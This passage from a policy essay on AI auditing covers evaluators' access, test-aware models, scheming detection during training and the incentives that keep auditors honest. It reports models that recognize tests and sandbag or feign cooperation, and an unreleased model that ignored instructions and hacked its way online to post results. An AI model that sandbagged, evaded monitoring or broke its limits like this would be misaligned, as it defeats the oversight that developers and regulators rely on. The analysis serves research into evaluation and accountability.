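Even an auditor with private knowledge can detect only implausible answers. A provider that keeps a separate, fair and accurate model for auditors passes, just as the diesel cars did. To catch it, the auditor has to compare the answers it receives with those that customers get. If 15 percent of the answers differ, asking 20 of the same questions through ordinary customer accounts reveals at least one difference 96 percent of the time. Many AI models vary their answers at random, so a real comparison would need more questions. The comparison is impossible for a model that the developer uses only internally, which has no customers. An evaluator working inside the company would instead have to check the company's records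 to confirm that it was testing the version staff use.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently under test without any help from its developer. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use very reliably. Some underperform on tests of dangerous abilities or appear more cooperative than they are. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo had observed by May 2026. A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave worse outside it, but its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

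Kovařík and colleagues illustrate how much weaker the evidence from tests is when an AI can recognize them, using a coding assistant that has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would write harmful code in 1 percent of tasks, passing 1,000 tests reduces the chance that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognizes every test can pass them all, so the chance stays at 50 percent. Even if it failed to recognize 1 percent of the tests and misbehaved in 1 percent of those, passing all 1,000 would lower the chance only to about 48 percent.

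The developer can therefore be honestly mistaken about its own model. Liability and fees give it a reason to act on what it knows, but they can't make it reveal a danger it has missed. A bet on the evaluator's result could even reward the mistake, because a model that behaves well in every test will pass both the developer's examination and the evaluator's.

### What tests of the final version miss

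Evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Models can do serious harm while the developer uses them internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Models may also recognize that they are being tested.

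Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another incident that, like the Hugging Face one, happened before release. Another unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent either incident. UK AISI describes a more sophisticated approach that tests a model at intervals throughout its life, for instance when it surpasses the previous best model during training or gains new tools after release.

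Testing a model during training can also reveal tendencies that are no longer visible in the final version. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it is careful about when to misbehave and nobody can understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier version might still be careless, or its reasoning might be easy to understand. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, but considers it likely enough to justify three kinds of assessment.

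| Assessment | What the evaluator examines | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Versions of the model saved during training | A tendency that later disappears from view | Rivals could use large amounts of the model's raw reasoning to copy it |
| Data inspections | Training examples, tasks and rewards | Whether training taught or rewarded the tendency | Some secrets are short enough for a person to remember |
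| Process reviews | The developer's record of warning signs and its responses | How often the developer trained warning signs away | Nobody knows how much of this is acceptable |

An evaluator can test checkpoints by querying them itself or by sending its tests to the developer to run. Sending them protects the developer's secrets but reveals the evaluator's tests. Apollo prefers that the evaluator query the checkpoints itself, partly because it can then follow up on unexpected results.

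A process review can change how a clean test result should be interpreted, because it can show whether the model failed earlier tests. Suppose one model in five starts with a dangerous tendency, and a test detects it 80 percent of the time without false alarms. After each failure, the developer retrains the model and tests it again until it passes, but each retraining has only a 20 percent chance of removing the tendency. A model that passes at the first attempt has about a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. One that passes only after a failure has a 44 percent chance. Someone who sees only the final pass can't tell these two cases apart.

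Developers have little commercial reason to look for a tendency that doesn't show in the finished product, and good reason to play down how often they trained warning signs away. But outside assessments during training can run in parallel with it, unlike most tests of the final version, so they needn't delay a release.

### From access to evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026), published after developers promised evaluators more access, considers how to make evaluation results useful. A result is evidence of safety only if a safe model is more likely to produce it than a dangerous one. If both would pass a test 95 percent of the time, a pass is no evidence that a model is safe, however deep the evaluator's access was.

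Searching a large record raises a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator can read any of a million transcripts of agents at work, and five show an agent evading its monitoring. If the evaluator reads 10,000 at random, it has only about a 5 percent chance of finding any of the five. It needs time, and either better search tools or a good idea of where to look. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Assessing specific claims, as Apollo recommends, also narrows the search. For example, an evaluator assessing the claim that no agent has evaded monitoring knows which records would count against it.

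Test results may also fail to carry over to other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific conditions of the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel warns that evaluations are becoming less accurate as they move from single models to systems of several agents, because more things can affect the result. Apollo acknowledges in its July post that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access.

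Evidence can also go out of date. In their summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was already expanding it. CNA reports that OpenAI later told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it had in use. The groups had found the original flaws themselves but had not verified the fixes.

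## Paying and choosing auditors so that they report truthfully

Deep access and a good test achieve little if the auditor keeps a bad finding to itself. The developer often chooses the auditor, controls its access and pays its fee, so the auditor may have reasons to keep quiet even without a bribe.

### The price of an auditor's silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies organizations with three levels: a principal who sets the rewards, a supervisor who gathers information and an agent who does the work. For AI, these are the regulator, auditor and developer. If the principal can see every payment, it can get honest reports cheaply, because a supervisor on a flat fee gains nothing by lying.

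Secret payments can stop an auditor from reporting truthfully. In one of Tirole's examples, an engineer checks a sample of a worker's output for faults. The engineer can always understate the number, and the employer sees only that the goods arrive. If the engineer hides faults, he and the worker can share the money the employer would have deducted from the worker's pay. The engineer's reports are then worthless, so the employer is better off not hiring an engineer.

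In Tirole's 1986 analysis, a supervisor (here, the auditor) can hide evidence but not forge it, and the principal (the regulator) can pay the supervisor to report it. Suppose an auditor finds proof that a model is dangerous. If the auditor reports it, the regulator blocks the release and the developer loses its profit of 10. The developer would therefore pay up to 10 for silence, so the regulator must pay the auditor at least 10 for the proof. It shouldn't pay much more, because at a reward of 12, the developer and the auditor would together earn more from a dangerous model that the auditor reports than from a safe one that the developer releases.

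Blocking a model with two bad signals prevents a net loss of 4. The reward itself only transfers money, but raising it through taxes may waste some. If the waste is 30 cents per dollar, a reward of 10 costs society 3, which is less than the loss it prevents. If the waste is more than 40 cents per dollar, it exceeds that loss.

Tirole expects most hidden payments to be favours rather than money. A developer could offer an evaluator further contracts, early access to models or jobs for its staff. If the auditor values favours at 60 percent of what they cost the developer, a favour that costs 10 is worth only 6 to the auditor, so a reward of 6 for reporting truthfully is enough to offset it. But some favours are worth more to the auditor than they cost the developer. Inviting an evaluator back next year, for example, may cost a developer little and be worth a lot to a small nonprofit.

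Long relationships make it easier to exchange favours, because each side can return one later. Tirole sees this as one reason why companies hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants between posts. Changing AI auditors regularly would have a drawback, because each new team would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

Larger penalties on developers also increase the bribe they would pay an auditor to stay quiet. A developer that would lose its profit of 10 and pay a fine of 90 if the auditor reported a problem would pay up to 100 to prevent the report. The regulator can match that with a reward of 100, using the fine to cover 90, so its own outlay is still 10. But a reward that large gives the auditor a strong reason to report problems that don't exist.

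### Rewards and false alarms

The main objection to paying auditors for bad findings is that they may invent them. A regulator can respond by paying only for findings backed by evidence, such as logs. If auditors can't forge that evidence, they earn nothing by raising a false alarm.

With AI models, however, an auditor can produce misleading evidence without forging anything. It can run a contrived scenario hundreds of times and submit the one transcript in which the model misbehaves. If this has a 20 percent chance of persuading the regulator and the reward is 10, the auditor gains 2 on average by trying. To remove that gain, the auditor must lose at least 2.5 each time the regulator rejects its evidence. The regulator can also demand a record of every attempt, so that it sees the harmless transcripts too.

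### Why a certifier may reveal very little

A certifier can leave the public uninformed even if it takes no bribes. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) shows that a certifier without competitors may earn the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

In the earlier example with five equally common risk levels, models sell for 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6 if customers know the level. Suppose developers cannot prove their models' risk levels themselves, and a certifier gives the same certificate to every model. Certified models then sell for the average price of 12. If customers assume the worst about a model without a certificate, they pay only 6 for it. The certifier can therefore charge each developer 6, the difference between the two prices, even though customers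 learn nothing from the certificate.

If the certifier revealed every model's true level, the developers of the worst models wouldn't buy a certificate. At best, the certifier could charge 4.5 and sell to the developers of the top three, earning an average of 2.7 per model instead of 6.

The certifier does turn away models bad enough to reduce its total income. If the worst model harmed customers by 24, it would be worth −4 to them, and they would pay nothing for an uncertified model. The certifier would then earn 54 by certifying only the other four, at 13.5 each, compared with 50 by certifying all five.

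Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a rival certifier could offer the developer of the safest model a certificate that proves the model's safety level, which would raise the model's price from 12 to 18. Once that developer leaves the first certifier, the average quality of the remaining models falls, so the developer of the next-safest model wants to leave too.

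According to *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), Lizzeri's result still holds when certifiers can be bribed, because nobody would bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. The result changes if producers choose the quality of their products, since they have little reason to invest in quality that customers can't see. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* finds that a monopoly certifier then gives noisy signals of quality. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) finds that a profit-seeking certifier creates the situation in Dye's model, where some sellers have evidence and others have none, so the market learns only part of what sellers know. A regulator that wanted as much transparency as possible would choose a less precise test than the profit-seeking certifier does.

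These economic models concern products whose customers care about quality. If the harm falls on other people, customers won't pay for a safety certificate, but developers will if the law requires one for release. In the release example, such a certificate is worth 10 to every developer, whatever the developer's signal. A certifier that cares only about fees then earns the most by passing every AI model.

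### Shopping for a favourable verdict

Competition can also make certificates less informative if developers see an auditor's verdict before deciding whether to publish it. Suppose one model in five is dangerous. A safe model passes any auditor's test, while a dangerous one has a 30 percent chance of passing. If a developer hires one auditor and publishes the result, a model that passes has a 7 percent chance of being dangerous. If the developer can privately hire three auditors whose errors are independent, a dangerous model has a 66 percent chance of passing at least one test. A model with a published pass then has a 14 percent chance of being dangerous, even though all three auditors are honest.

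Auditors may also become more lenient to attract clients. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of credit ratings. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged bundles of debt more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

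In 2008, New York's attorney general and the rating agencies agreed that clients would have to pay upfront. An agency that already has its fee has less reason to please the client, but it may still want the next contract. The client can also discard a poor rating unless it has to publish every rating it orders.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and her colleagues tested a more thorough reform with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court had required highly polluting plants there to submit yearly reports from private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. The rules already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to withdraw the certification of auditors that filed false reports.

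These safeguards did not work well. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300 at the time. Taking the pollution readings cost more than that, so some auditors probably didn't take them all.

The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the rules for their audits.

| | Ordinary rules | New rules |
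|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool pays 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

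The trial showed that the ordinary audits were inaccurate. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but when the colleges repeated the readings at these plants, 59 percent were above it. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

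The new rules reduced false readings of this kind by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the improvement came from better incentives and not just from better auditors. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. Honest reports posed the greatest risk to these plants, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants.

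The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks (the repeat readings by the colleges) give weak incentives if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency attracts clients. Higher pay without back-checks is also ineffective if plants can make side payments. Non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus further improved reporting in the second year.

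### What carries over to AI

A law could require that AI auditors be assigned at random and paid from a central pool. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, whereas few evaluators are qualified to examine frontier models, and their skills differ. Random assignment might send a specialist in biological risks to assess a monitoring system. The regulator would have to choose from the few evaluators with the right skills, who would probably know the developer well.

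Back-checks are harder to copy in AI audits. The colleges repeated the auditor's pollution measurements at the same places and in the same way, usually within a couple of weeks. But the result of an AI test depends on the testers' prompts, tools and effort, so two honest teams may reach different results. It would be unfair to cut one team's pay because the other got a higher score.

AI tests are easier to repeat than pollution tests in one respect, because a saved checkpoint stays the same while a plant's pollution changes from day to day. If the developer keeps the checkpoint, the tools and the logs, a second team can rerun some of the tests or reread a random sample of transcripts. The team can't easily repeat an interview, or an attack on a monitoring system that the developer has since changed.

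Back-checks must also have consequences for the auditor. If the regulator rechecks one audit in five, and a recheck reveals a suppressed finding 60 percent of the time, an auditor that hides a finding has a 12 percent chance of exposure. The loss from exposure must then be at least 50 to deter the auditor from accepting a favour worth 6. A small evaluator may not have that much future work to lose, in which case the regulator would have to recheck more audits.

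The engineering colleges were suited to back-checks because they never worked as auditors for these plants. A public body such as UK AISI could back-check audits of AI developers, provided that developers had to give it access. If the regulator could respond only with small fines, more honest audits would affect AI developers less than they affected Gujarat's plants.

### Paying auditors when nobody misbehaves

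An honest auditor may still use poor methods. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) studies how a government should pay AI auditors if it can't tell which have invested in good methods. In the model, an auditor that invests has a net loss of 1 before any government payment, while one that doesn't invest breaks even. AI companies can see how good an auditor is before they choose how carefully to work.

One option, which Bova calls an *adversarial incentive*, is to pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Suppose the bounty is 3, investing in good auditing costs 1, and an auditor that invests catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time. While companies are unsafe, investing earns the auditor 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 on average. But companies soon learn to work safely whenever they face a good auditor. The auditor then earns no bounties and loses the 1 it invested, so it stops investing,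 and companies become unsafe again.

Bova instead recommends *vigilant incentives*. The government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the auditor missed. With a payment of 1.2, the results are as follows when companies work safely only under a good auditor:

| Scheme | Auditor that invests | Auditor that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Payment that the government can take back | 0.2 | 0 |

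In simulations where auditors and companies copy their more successful peers, bounties had almost no effect on either group. Vigilant incentives led many but not all auditors to invest, and made companies safer. But good auditors sometimes slow down companies whose risks are low enough that society would prefer them to go faster. The model's results are also weaker when only about ten AI companies compete, rather than the usual 50.

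Vigilant incentives require the government to discover what auditors miss, and the figures in the table assume that it always does. If it discovers only a quarter of missed cases, an auditor that doesn't invest keeps three-quarters of its payment on average, so the payment must be at least 4 to make investing worthwhile. Bova accepts that the government needs strong monitoring of its own. Auditors may also be reluctant to join a scheme in which one missed case can put them out of business. Those that join may raise too many alarms if they lose their payment for missing a danger but lose nothing for a false alarm.

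Bova finds that adding bounties to vigilant incentives weakens them, but this does not contradict Tirole's reward for evidence, because Bova's model has no bribes. Tirole's reward is meant to stop an auditor from selling evidence it already has, while Bova's payment is meant to make it worthwhile for the auditor to develop the ability to find evidence. A generous regular payment that an auditor loses for hiding a finding could serve both purposes, if the regulator can detect enough hidden findings.

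Bova warns that a reputation system can have the same effect as a cash bounty if evaluators earn trust and future work mainly by catching unsafe behaviour. Publicity might reward AI evaluators in this way, since a finding of serious misconduct attracts much more attention than a careful report of no wrongdoing.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter sets out minimum conditions for independence. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators they embed, or have other significant business with them. Evaluators' funding should be secure even if their conclusions are unflattering, and they should not accept payments that depend on their findings. That ban excludes bribes, but it would also exclude Tirole's reward and Bova's bounties. Pay for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would need an exception or a careful definition, because it depends on how an auditor's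 findings compare with somebody else's in a back-check.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, does not appear to meet all of these conditions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A critical report could put that business at risk. But Accenture has many other clients, so it may depend less on Anthropic than a small evaluator would. Anthropic acknowledges that funding standards are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

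METR takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), so it avoids one source of pressure. The policy means it could not have accepted payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident. It reviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

Auditors who refuse AI companies' money can still have other ties to those companies. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

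The need for future access can also put pressure on evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Future access is one of the favours that Tirole's model covers, and evaluators who refuse payment still need it. A similar worry influenced how METR and Redwood Research edited their report on the Hugging Face incident.

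| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main pressure on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Fees and other joint business |
| METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic and METR agree | METR | Future access |
| Annual audit under Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Future contracts |
| Gujarat trial | A lottery | A central pool | Back-checks and pay for accuracy |

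Tom's Guide reports that in the White House Accord of September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers committed to independent external auditors. But the accord is voluntary and the companies still largely control the terms, so it doesn't settle how auditors should be chosen and paid.

California has begun to regulate evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for the "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a register of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers should have to embed evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. A regulator could assign auditors at random from the register. But if developers still choose and pay the auditors on it, the conflict of interest remains.

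Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Contributions would have to be compulsory, because otherwise a developer could respond to a critical report by leaving the pool. The pool would also need to assign evaluators to developers, who could otherwise still favour lenient ones when deciding whom to admit.

### Licensed verifiers or insurers

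Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, propose a market of private verifiers under public control. The government decides which outcomes developers must achieve, for example on biological risk or child safety. Verifiers compete for licences, then design and run the tests. The government can revoke a verifier's licence if it misleads the government, loses its independence or lets its methods become obsolete. Hadfield has developed this idea in academic work, and Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model legislation for it. They argue that private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than public agencies, but that only a government can legitimately decide which risks are acceptable.

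Several legislatures are considering or trying schemes in which outside verifiers certify AI developers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them. It would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because insurers could lose their own money if their assessments were wrong.

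The threat of losing a licence can keep a verifier honest, but only if the government is likely to discover lenient work. Suppose a verifier can gain 6 by passing a dangerous model that has a 1.4 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the government revokes licences only after disasters, the licence must be worth almost 430 to deter the verifier. With the back-checks described above, a licence worth 50 is enough.

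A certificate that also reduces a developer's liability is worth more to the developer, who would therefore offer more for a lenient verdict. LawAI, writing when SB 813 appeared to have failed, described a version of the bill that would have shielded developers from liability if they met an accredited body's standards. An Ohio bill that Hadfield and Freedman describe would have courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless a victim proved otherwise.

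An assessor that also insures the developer has a financial stake in being right. If an insurer covers all the harm and a bad signal raises the expected harm from 8 to 14, a developer saves 6 in premiums by getting the insurer to ignore the signal. But the insurer then loses 6 on average, so they have no joint gain to share. Tirole describes a similar exception to his result, in which secret deals do no damage because the supervisor bears all the risk and doesn't mind bearing it. Developers can still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer will lose money if its leniency leads to claims.

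This advantage shrinks when the policy covers only part of the harm. If a disaster would cost 1,000, an insurer with a policy limit of 100 expects to pay 0.8 after a good signal and 1.4 after a bad one. It would not spend 1 on a test that distinguishes the two, because its expected payments differ by only 0.6, although the expected harm to society differs by 6. The insurer may also learn little from experience. If it covers ten models with bad signals, it has an 87 percent chance of seeing no disaster, so careless underwriting can look profitable for years.

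Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers can't price AI risks without clear liability rules, which only governments can provide. They expect insurers to offer verified developers lower premiums, so the two proposals can work together. If the insurer rather than the developer chose and paid the verifier, the verifier would work for a company that loses money when a developer is wrongly passed. That arrangement suits harms that insurers can afford to cover, such as data breaches. The insurer has too little at stake in catastrophes whose damage would far exceed any policy limit.

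*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need deep access. Private auditors, under public oversight, could audit security and company procedures and run tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The recommendation draws on nine auditing regimes, mostly in American industries. For example, public bodies are heavily involved in checking aircraft, where mistakes can kill many people, while private auditors examine the security of radio devices. The paper compares how these regimes divide the work but does not measure which are most effective.

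By one estimate, a public body auditing AI developers in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees. The same source suggests paying for it from public budgets and industry fees. Public auditors don't depend on developers for future contracts, although they may still hope to work for one later.
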